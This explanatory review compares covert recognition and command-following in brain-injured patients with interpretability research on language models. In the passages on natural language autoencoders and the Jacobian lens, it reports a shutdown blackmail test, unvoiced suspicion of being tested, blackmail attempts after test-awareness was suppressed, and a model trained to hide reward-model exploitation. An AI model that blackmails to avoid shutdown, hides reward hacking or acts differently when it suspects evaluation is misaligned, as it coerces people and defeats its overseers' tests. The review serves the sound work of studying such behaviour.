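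Slow relearning does not prove that information is gone, either. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also mentions models whose refusals resist hostile retraining. Such a model might retain an answer but still not give it after many rounds of training that would get an ordinary model to answer again.

To show that knowledge was usable before retraining, an examiner needs evidence from before retraining. For models, this could be a prompt that brings out the answer or a recognition signal in the activations, though Dingeto found that this signal had mostly disappeared after some kinds of unlearning. For de Haan's patient, the evidence is that faces he could not recognise changed his reaction times to printed names before anyone had taught him whose faces they were.

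## Reading content from brain activity and from activations

Researchers can record brain activity without needing an answer from the patient. For example, they can show a face to someone who cannot recognise faces and measure how the brain responds. They can record a language model's activations in much the same way. In both cases, the hard part is finding out what the recorded activity represents.

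### Brain waves in FE

When a face appears, the voltage on the viewer's scalp changes slightly over the next second. This change, called an event-related potential, is usually too small to see in a single recording, so researchers average the recordings from many presentations.

Bobes and colleagues recorded these potentials in FE, the man who could no longer recognise his family by their faces. They mixed photographs of 16 relatives and family friends, taken before his accident, with photographs of 84 strangers. In two sessions a year apart, they asked FE which faces were familiar, and he classed every face as unfamiliar.

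A rare item that matters to the viewer usually produces a positive wave known as the P300. Familiar faces made up just 16% of the series, and only they produced the wave in FE. Nine people who knew nobody in the photographs showed no difference between the two groups of faces, so FE's response did not come from something like the style of the family pictures. The wave also tended to be larger for the faces of people FE rated as more familiar on hearing their names.

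The timing is evidence about how covert recognition works. In the neural network of Farah and colleagues, damage to the face system leaves a weak signal, which should take longer to build up. But FE's responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces began to differ after about 425 milliseconds, compared with 485 for his wife, who recognised all the familiar faces. FE's earlier start means little, because the researchers defined the start as the first statistically reliable difference, which depends on the noise in each recording. Still, his responses showed no sign of the expected delay. An earlier brain response, which is larger for faces than for objects, also came at the normal time in FE, and he did well on tests of matching faces, so the early stages of face processing seemed to work.

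In FE's wife, the P300 was strongest over the middle and back of the head, while in FE it was strongest towards the front. To check whether his injury had distorted the signal, the researchers gave him a task he could do, pressing a key whenever a face appeared upside down. The upside-down faces produced a wave in the normal position on the head, while the familiar faces again produced one towards the front. His response to familiar faces was therefore probably different in kind from his wife's, rather than a weaker version of it.

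These recordings distinguished people FE had known from strangers and roughly indicated how well he had known them, but they did not show who each person was. The skin responses of Bauer's patient LF were more specific, because they depended on whether a name matched the face.

FE could use some of this information when asked the right question. He saw 14 pairs of faces, each with one person he knew well and one stranger. When asked which person he could confidently recognise, he chose the familiar one 8 times, close to chance. When asked which face seemed less unfamiliar, he chose the familiar one 12 times, which someone guessing would do in fewer than one in a hundred tests. He said afterwards that he had been guessing. When asked which face was more trustworthy, he chose the familiar one 10 times. Bobes and colleagues also count this as better than chance, but someone guessing would get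 10 or more about 9% of the time.

### Changes of identity in a brain scanner

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of large groups of neurons. A brain area usually responds less when the same stimulus appears twice in a row. If the response recovers when one feature of the stimulus changes, the area is probably sensitive to that feature.

Fox, Iaria and colleagues (2013), in *Residual fMRI sensitivity for identity changes in acquired prosopagnosia*, used this effect to study three patients. Each trial showed two photographs in quick succession. The second showed the same person with the same expression, a different person with the same expression, or the same person with a different expression. The patients' only task was to press a key when they saw an upside-down face. The six scans averaged for each patient included 192 pairs of each kind, enough to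 look for effects in individuals.

Each patient had at least two areas that responded more when the person shown changed. Across all three patients, 7 of the 16 surviving face areas did this, and chance alone would produce about one. None of the areas responded reliably to a change of expression.

The researchers doubt that all of these areas were detecting identity. Two people's faces usually differ more than two expressions on one face, so an area might respond to any large change in shape. Because the photographs showed strangers, the responses could not reveal memories of particular people.

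The patients may also have noticed the changes. All three scored normally on a standard test of matching unfamiliar faces, though they had some difficulty with a harder one. Two showed no covert recognition of famous faces in behavioural tests, and the third could not take those tests because he recognised the well-known photographs. The scans therefore show that parts of the face system still worked, but they are weak evidence of covert knowledge.

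### Probes for knowing and for saying

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for something more specific if they have labelled examples of it. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained two probes on each of seven open models. One predicted whether a mathematics problem could be solved, and the other whether the model's response treated it as solvable.

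The test set had 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. One variant was to count the licence plates with two different letters, with the added condition that the two letters are the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170. The probe for solvability classed the problem as unsolvable, while the probe for the response correctly indicated that the model was treating it as solvable.

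The table shows how often each probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 50%. The last column compares the two probes' directions. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Model | Problem is unsolvable | Response treats it as unsolvable | Similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 84% | 0.26 |
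| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 73% | 90% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 79% | 83% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87% | 94% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 82% | 85% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 85% | 93% | 0.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81% | 88% | 0.38 |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that models represent knowing and saying separately, and found that warnings in the prompt mostly changed the models' responses. When Gemma's prompt included a warning that a problem was very likely unsolvable, only the response probe's prediction changed in 55% of cases, and only the solvability probe's prediction changed in 8%.

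But the researchers trained the probes on combined activations from all the prompts, which partly explains this result. A problem's solvability doesn't depend on the prompt, so the solvability probe learned to give the same output under different prompts. The other probe's labels changed whenever a warning changed the model's response. The solvability probe would therefore tend to be more stable even if the warnings did affect what the model knew.

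The researchers also use the solvability labels, which describe the problems, as a stand-in for what the model knows. A probe might learn to detect signs of editing even if the model hasn't understood that the problem has no solution. One of the prompts could also have given the answer away, since it told the model what was probably wrong with the problem and the researchers used it only with unsolvable problems.

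Steering Qwen3-4B-Instruct by adding the directions at full strength made it give up on 60% to 80% of solvable problems in the worst cases, up from 1%. The researchers avoided most of this damage by steering only at tokens where the solvability probe put the probability that the problem was unsolvable above one half. The model then said more often that unsolvable problems had no answer. In Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed the probes' readings but had no measurable effect on how often the models gave up.

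Steering Gemma and Llama along the direction for the response did not change their responses either. The intervention may have been in the wrong place, in which case it shows little about whether these models use what they know.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe finds only what someone has thought to look for. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that does not require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how they train one model to describe an activation in English and another to recover the activation from the description.

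Both models start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, and the researchers insert the activation where the vector for one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a description a few short paragraphs long. The other model, the reconstructor, receives only this description. The reconstructor contains the layers up to the one that the activation came from, plus a final step that turns its own activations into an estimate of the original activation.

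If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the estimate, training tries to reduce

error = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between the two. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which means that it writes several descriptions and training makes the ones that led to better estimates more likely.

This objective doesn't require readable English. The two models could develop a private code, and in early experiments some descriptions did turn into garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model, and they penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French. These changes made the estimates only slightly worse, so most of the useful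 information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The reconstruction score compares the error with that of a system that always guesses the average activation:

score = 1 − error / (average of ‖*h* − average *h*‖²).

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The Claude models in the study reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the reconstructor can recover 70% of the variation among activations from the text, not that 70% of the statements in the text are true.

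One experiment tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and gave both versions to the reconstructor. They steered the model with the difference between its two estimates. About half the time, the model ended its line with a word such as "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

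The method also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model began to write in it. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

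The descriptions are most relevant to covert knowledge when they contain something that the model does not say. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, to see whether it will blackmail him. In one run, the model declined and never mentioned that it might be in a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

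Nobody can check this against what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions became more or less common when they should. For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the conversation as suspicious if any description mentioned a test.

This happened in 2 of 50 conversations from ordinary programming work, both about designing tests. It happened in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. The researchers steered the model both towards and away from the idea of being tested on six evaluations, and the rate changed in the expected direction on all six. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences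 were too small to be reliable.

These rates do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. With 50 descriptions per conversation, false alarms in one description out of a thousand would flag about 5% of conversations, if the errors were independent. Comparisons between conditions are more informative, because the same rule applies to each.

The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, suspicion appeared more often in the model's responses than in the descriptions. This seems to be mainly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand. Yet even descriptions taken right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention it. A description with no sign of suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

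The researchers also tried the method on a model that had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer this. An AI agent had to find the underlying cause of such habits. With the descriptions, it could succeed without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not done reliably. But descriptions from a later layer mentioned only particular habits, not the reward models behind them.

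### False details

The descriptions often contain errors. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. The errors were usually related to the text's subject, and the descriptions were right about general themes more often than about names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

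The reconstructor is only a weak check on these errors. On average, the estimate was worse after removing a true statement from a description than after removing a false one, but this difference was unreliable for individual statements. The share of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even though the reconstruction score rose.

A claim about what the model is thinking is much harder to check than a claim about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may add its own inferences. Suppose an activation encodes only that a question is formatted like an exam. The verbaliser might infer from this that the question is part of a test and write that the model suspects one, even if the original model never did.

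### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), the philosophers Šekrst and Geld object to using reconstruction to judge the method's descriptions. They argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation, not that the description is true of it.

They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone might be enough for the reconstructor to estimate the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news would add nothing to the score, and replacing it with a false claim would not lower the score as long as the new wording led to much the same estimate.

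In another of their examples, a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first description indicates how the model arrived at it. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would give both descriptions the same score. To find out what the model's internal state does, a researcher has to intervene on it. In earlier work on this question, researchers replaced the model's representation of Texas with one of California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

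Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened in several cases, including the rhyme about the rabbit. Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They are less convinced by the tests for suspicion. A state that reflected only how artificial a prompt looked would also become more common in evaluations and less common after realistic rewriting.

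They seem right about what the score can establish, but how much this matters depends on the claim. Identifying the information and ruling out the verbaliser as its source may be enough to show that a model has information it did not report. A claim that the model believes it is in a test, or is acting on that belief, requires evidence about how the information affects the model. Šekrst and Geld add that such evidence is hardest to get for hidden goals and deception, where the method would be most useful.

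### Finding what a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, another method from Anthropic, produces single words instead of sentences, which leaves less room for invention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026. The lens looks for parts of an activation that tend to make the model say a particular word, either immediately or later.

The researchers measure how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. For small changes, this relationship is roughly linear, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix can describe it. They average the matrices over many positions in a thousand texts:

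*J*ₗ = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at layer *l*).

To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J*ₗ and then apply the model's usual last step, which gives each token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. The logit lens, which Cywiński and colleagues used, omits the multiplication by *J*ₗ and so works less well in earlier layers.

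Averaging across texts separates what a representation is about from how the model uses it in a particular text. Suppose that strengthening one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 in three different texts. It also raises "eight" by 0.9 in the first text, which asks how many legs the animal has, but has no effect on "eight" in the other two. Judging from the first text alone, the direction would seem to stand for "eight". On average, though, it raises "spider" by 0.6 and "eight" by only 0.3, so the lens labels it "spider".

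In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unspoken step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time.

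### A small reportable set

The lens directions make up only a small part of what the model represents. At any moment, about 25 of them are active beyond what chance would produce, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers compare this set to a global workspace, which in theories of human consciousness is a limited store of information that many parts of the brain can use and that a person can report.

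The lens is designed to find directions that affect what the model says, so it is no surprise that changing them changes its reports. To test whether changing other representations of the same idea can also do this, the researchers built a representation of each idea without the lens, by recording the model's activations as it was about to talk about the idea. They then split each representation into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation.

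In one test, the model had to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers swapped its choice for another item and checked whether the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. It did in 59% of trials when they swapped only the lens part and in 5% when they made an equally large change to the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, swapping it had no effect. Most of the model's representation of an idea therefore affected the report only through the lens directions.

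Other experiments show a model using information that is not in the reportable set. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage with lines of roughly equal length. The model broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers until the researchers asked how long a line was, and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but did not change where the model broke its lines.

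The model also used the same fact differently depending on the task. After the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". It then identified the passage as French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

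This resembles what happens in patients whose knowledge affects one task but not another. But asking the model for the length of a line was enough to make that information reportable, whereas asking FE who was in a photograph did not help him.

### What suppression impaired

If the reportable set is needed only for some kinds of work, removing it should leave other abilities intact. At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, to avoid simply blocking its answers.

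Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. Even with the strongest suppression, it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review was positive, deciding whether a sentence was grammatical and finding answers in a text. It did much worse at translation, summarising, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero.

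On school mathematics problems, the model did far better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Writing the steps down may have removed the need to hold them in the reportable set, which could explain why the model could still do some tasks.

Under suppression, the model also used less language about feelings and sensations and sounded more mechanical when asked to narrate its stream of thought. The same happened when it described another person's experience. The effect therefore seems to concern how the model writes about experience in general, and it does not show that the model's descriptions of its own experience were accurate.

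Suppressing particular words gave clearer evidence about suspicions of being tested. In a version of the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 said in its reasoning that it was probably in a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. This meets Šekrst and Geld's requirement that changing the representation should change the behaviour. The suspicion was only part of the reason for the model's good behaviour, since it still declined in most runs and often explained that blackmail is wrong.

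### Content that a model cannot put into words

The lens can reveal things that a model does not say. In a model with the same kind of hidden goal as the one that added chocolate to recipes, it showed the words "reward" and "bias" even when the question was unrelated. It showed neither word in a comparison model without the goal. But the lens looks specifically for content that a model could have said, which is the only kind a model can hide.

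A model may use knowledge that never reaches the reportable set. The researchers warn that it might carry out a well-practised kind of misbehaviour automatically, the way it breaks lines of text. The lens may also miss knowledge that is reportable, since it names only ideas that correspond to a single token. It also finds little in the first third of the layers, perhaps because it cannot read what is there.

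Natural language autoencoders can describe more complicated ideas, but they may have a similar weakness, because the verbaliser is a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a certain trigger appears in its input. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not know whether their method would find it.

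A method that looked only for activity leading to speech might also have missed FE's response to his family's faces. A linear probe avoids this problem in models. It can find the length of a line even when the model can't put it into words at that moment, but only if someone has thought to look for line length and has measured the lines.

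## Asking for an internal response on command

FE's brain responded differently to his family than to strangers, without any effort on his part. Such a response shows that information is present, but because it may be automatic, it is poor evidence that a person understands what is happening. An examiner can learn more by giving an instruction that the subject can follow without speaking or moving, and checking whether the recorded activity changes as instructed.

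### Imagining tennis

People in a vegetative state are sometimes awake, with their eyes open, but show no sign of awareness. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months after a traffic accident. According to Scientific American's *Is Anybody in There?*, her brain responded to ordinary speech in the same way as the brains of healthy volunteers. Since these responses could be automatic, the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her home. Imagining tennis activated the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements, while imagining walking through her home activated areas involved in navigation.

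To do this, she had to understand the instruction, remember it and keep imagining for 30 seconds after each cue, as Casselman described in Discover magazine. An automatic response to a single word would probably fade much sooner.

Nachev and Husain, and Greenberg in a separate comment, still thought that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the brain activity automatically. Owen's group replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that further data and earlier imaging studies ruled this out. The long duration of the activity supports their reply. But each task had a different cue word, so the design could not fully distinguish following an instruction from reacting to a word. A better test would use the same words every time and make the response depend on something that only a patient who understood could supply.

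### Answering questions by imagery

Monti and colleagues reported such a test in *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010). They first gave the two imagery tasks to 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège, and five could change their brain activity on request. Four of the five were among the 23 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, according to *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness*. When the researchers re-examined the five at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three and none in two.

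One of the five was a man who had made no intelligible response for five years. The researchers asked him simple questions, such as whether he had a brother, and told him to imagine one of the activities for "yes" and the other for "no". Discover's *Scans Unlock Hidden Life in Vegetative Brains* reports that he answered five of six questions correctly.

Tossing a coin would get at least five of the six answers right about 11% of the time. The result is stronger evidence than that figure implies, because someone who was not following the instructions would probably produce neither pattern clearly, rather than one of the two at random. It also counters the objection about trigger words, because both activities were possible responses to every question, and which one he imagined depended on the answer.

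The man was communicating deliberately, so he was giving a report, even though he gave it through a scanner. He had knowledge that he could not express by moving or speaking, and imagery let him express it. Another way to communicate would not have helped FE say who was in a photograph, because FE could already speak.

Researchers chose these two tasks partly because they work well in healthy people. *The Clinical Utility of fMRI for Identifying Covert Awareness* describes them as the most robust tasks for detecting activity in individual volunteers. But the best task for volunteers may not be the best for patients. *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies* describes a study in which healthy people did better at imagining tennis, while imagining squeezing a hand was more accurate for detecting command-following in patients.

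### A dispute about statistics

Many patients cannot go into a scanner, for example because they have metal implants. Electroencephalography (EEG), the kind of scalp recording used with FE, can be done at the bedside. In 2011 Cruse and colleagues reported in The Lancet that 3 of 16 patients in a vegetative state produced distinguishable EEG patterns when asked to imagine moving their right hand or their toes. Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in 2013 and argued that Cruse's team had wrongly treated trials as independent. When Goldfine's team allowed for this, the evidence for the three patients disappeared. Cruse and colleagues defended their analysis.

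Wrongly assuming that trials are independent can make a result look much less likely to be chance than it is. Suppose a patient receives 120 instructions in eight blocks, each with 15 instructions of one kind, and a computer identifies the instruction correctly from the EEG on 75 trials. If the trials were independent, guessing would do at least this well only about 0.4% of the time. But drowsiness and muscle tension change slowly, so all the trials in a block may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the instruction. In the extreme case, the computer gets whole blocks right or wrong, and its 75 correct trials amount to five blocks out of eight. Guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time.

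Researchers have since detected responses to spoken movement commands in other EEG studies. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes these responses in intensive care patients soon after injury and in patients who had been unresponsive for a long time.

### Three hundred and fifty-three patients

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies. Patients with cognitive motor dissociation show no response to commands at the bedside but respond to them on functional MRI or EEG. Six centres in several countries collected the data from 353 adults between 2006 and 2023. Half had traumatic injuries, and the median time since injury was about eight months. Examiners who did not know the imaging results assessed each patient with a standard behavioural scale. The commands given during functional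 MRI or EEG included imagining tennis, imagining opening and closing a hand, and trying to open and close it.

Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) responded on at least one of the imaging tests. They were typically younger than the others (median age about 31, compared with 45) and more often had traumatic injuries (65%, compared with 38%).

Just over half of the 60 had a diagnosis of "minimally conscious state minus", which means that they showed signs of awareness, such as following something with their eyes, but did not follow commands or speak intelligibly. The study's percentages imply that about 20% of the patients diagnosed as comatose or vegetative responded, compared with about 32% of the minimally conscious ones.

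The other 112 patients could follow commands visibly or show understanding in other ways at the bedside. Only 43 of them (38%) responded on the imaging tests, so the tests missed most of the patients who had already shown understanding. Some healthy volunteers also failed to respond, with response rates between 70% and 100% in the small groups that the centres had used to check their methods.

So many misses could have several causes. A patient may be able to squeeze a hand once but not keep up a mental task for several minutes, which requires more memory and attention. Awareness can also fluctuate from day to day. Finally, the strict statistical thresholds that the researchers set to avoid false alarms make it easier to miss a real response.

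### How little a negative result shows

Suppose that before the test, the probability that a patient can follow commands is *p*, and that the test detects a share *s* of patients who can. If it never gives a false alarm, then after a negative result

probability that the patient can follow commands = *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*).

With *p* at 50% and *s* at 38%, a negative result lowers the probability only to 38%. If the test worked as well on patients as on a group of volunteers with a 90% success rate, the same result would lower it to 9%. An examiner who checked the method only on healthy people would therefore be much too confident in a negative result.

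The same figures suggest that 25% may be an underestimate. If the tests also detected 38% of the unresponsive patients who could follow commands, about 65% of the 241 could follow them. Nobody knows whether the tests work equally well in the two groups, so this is not a serious estimate, but it shows how much any estimate depends on the share of cases the tests miss.

False alarms are harder to measure than misses. Researchers can measure misses by testing patients who visibly follow commands, but they have no group of unresponsive patients who certainly lack that ability. Using more tests also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If functional MRI and EEG each gave false alarms in 5% of patients without the ability, independently, about 10% of those who took both tests would have at least one.

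Bodien and colleagues found that the two methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between tests or that the methods measure different things. The tests could also disagree this much if each missed many able patients or gave frequent false alarms. The share of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different methods and recruited different patients. A positive result is still much more informative than a negative one, but it would be more convincing if the patient could repeat it.

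### Telling a model what to think about

Researchers can give a language model a similar task by telling it to copy a fixed sentence and think about something else while doing so. The copied text is the same whatever the model represents internally, so it cannot show whether the model followed the second instruction.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and, for comparison, to copy it without thinking about the word. He computed a direction for each word by recording a model's activations when it was about to talk about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then measured how closely the activations during copying pointed in the unrelated word's direction.

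All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most represented it more strongly than unrelated words. The difference between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers. In newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded before the final layer and so had almost no effect on the output. In the oldest models, it lasted through the final layer, as if they were about to output the word.

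As with "tennis" and "house", the word alone might trigger the response. Lindsey therefore tried prompts that mentioned the word positively or negatively without asking the model to do anything, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent. But promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. The models therefore responded to what the prompt asked for, not only to whether it sounded positive.

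### Silent arithmetic

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeated the copying task with the Jacobian lens, which shows words that a model is ready to say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When the model instead had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

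The arithmetic is a better test than a single word because neither "nine" nor "seven" appeared in the prompt, so an echo of the instruction cannot explain them. The result appeared much less often when the researchers told models to ignore the task, which suggests that models do not simply calculate automatically whenever they read an expression.

Even so, telling the model to ignore something made it appear more often than giving no instruction. People have a similar problem when they try not to think of a white bear. The researchers also found that mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. This is harder to reconcile with Lindsey's weak results for mentions, although he measured the difference between positive and negative wording, not the effect of the mention itself.

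As with line length, asking the model a question could be enough to make information appear in the lens. While the model read a passage that called for an adjective next, the lens showed "adjective" if the model had to name the next word's part of speech, but not if it only had to predict the word.

### Differences between models

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, gave the copying task to 25 open models, using 50 sentences and ten concepts. Their measure, *d′*, is how much an instruction to think about a concept raised that concept's strength, in units of the normal variation between sentences. They also asked for four levels of intensity and scored how well the measured strengths followed that order, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation. In another test, they asked models to think about the concept at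 one particular layer.

| Model | "Think about" (*d′*) | "Do not think about": reduction below baseline (*d′*) | Order of intensities | Aiming at one layer (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.027 |
| GLM 5.2 744B | 7.11 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | −0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.002 |

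The small values in the first column need caution because the researchers chose the best layer for each model, which tends to give a positive result even if there is no effect. The large values are far too big to come from that choice alone. When models were told to avoid thinking about a concept, its level stayed close to what it was when the prompt did not mention the concept. The instructions to think about the concept and to avoid thinking about it both named it, so the name alone cannot explain the difference between their results.

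How well a model suppresses a concept depends partly on how we measure it. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the activations still pointed somewhat towards the forbidden concept, as Lindsey had found in Claude. But they were smaller overall, so the concept's total strength was close to its normal level.

Models could also concentrate a concept in one part of the sentence, most reliably at the end, but none could concentrate it in a chosen layer. Gemma 3 27B kept a concept active while it factorised polynomials, though the effect was uncertain on the hardest problems. Its accuracy was no lower than without the extra instruction.

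Larger or newer models were not generally better at this. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest overall score, and within most families the newer models did worse. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the intended concept tended to appear in the lens more often with larger models. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that control in newer models may have shifted to forms that their measure misses, including some the lens can detect. If so, a low score, like a patient's negative scan, does not show that the ability is absent.

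Nobody trained these models to control their activations. In two Olmo models with earlier versions available, the overall score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end.

### Learning from labels and scores

In neurofeedback, people see a signal computed from their own brain activity and try to change it, often without knowing what it measures. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this for language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They chose a direction in a model's activations, recorded the activations for many sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where its activations fell along that direction. The prompt contained up to several hundred labelled sentences, and the model's weights stayed the same. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence or produce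 activations that matched a given label.

The models improved at both tasks as they saw more examples. They did best with a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. They could also learn directions with no obvious meaning, particularly those along which activations varied most. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control some of their own activations.

In May 2026, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel objected in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model might be able to predict the labels from the text alone. One sentence in the data describes telling a crying baby "I loved her", and another "I hated her". A model that learns that sentences like the first are labeled 1 and sentences like the second 0 can label new sentences without examining its activations.

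To remove this shortcut, they shuffled the moral labels before using them to find the direction. The resulting labels still came from the model's activations but were no longer related to morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For directions without an obvious meaning, they trained a linear probe on the token vectors alone, before any layer had processed them. The probe predicted the labels about as well as the model did, and sometimes better.

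The same objection applies to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), in which models had to report whether a fact they had learned in training or a conflicting claim in the prompt was stronger in their activations. Singh and colleagues could predict which was stronger at least as well from the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". In the original study, changing the activations directly while keeping the text the same also changed the models' reports accordingly, which rules out an explanation based on the text alone. Singh and colleagues reply that this shows only that the activations affect the answer, as they do in any task, not that the model is monitoring them.

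They are right that the earlier successes do not require access to activations. Their negative result is less decisive, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples even for a model with such access. Researchers can check a test for patients on people known to be able to follow commands. But no model is known to be able to read its own activations, so nobody can say how often this test would miss that ability.

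### Control with the text held fixed

A model that writes its own sentences can also change its activations by changing what it writes. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by having four models repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on its activations and tried to raise it without knowing what the score measured. For example, the score rewarded a more positive representation of the sentence in some sessions and a more negative one in others.

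Measured positivity rose in both kinds of session, and even when the scores were random, so simply comparing the first and last turns would have been misleading. When the researchers compared the two kinds of session, 45 of 120 tests showed a reliable difference in the right direction, but all the effects were small. More than half of the 45 came from one dataset.

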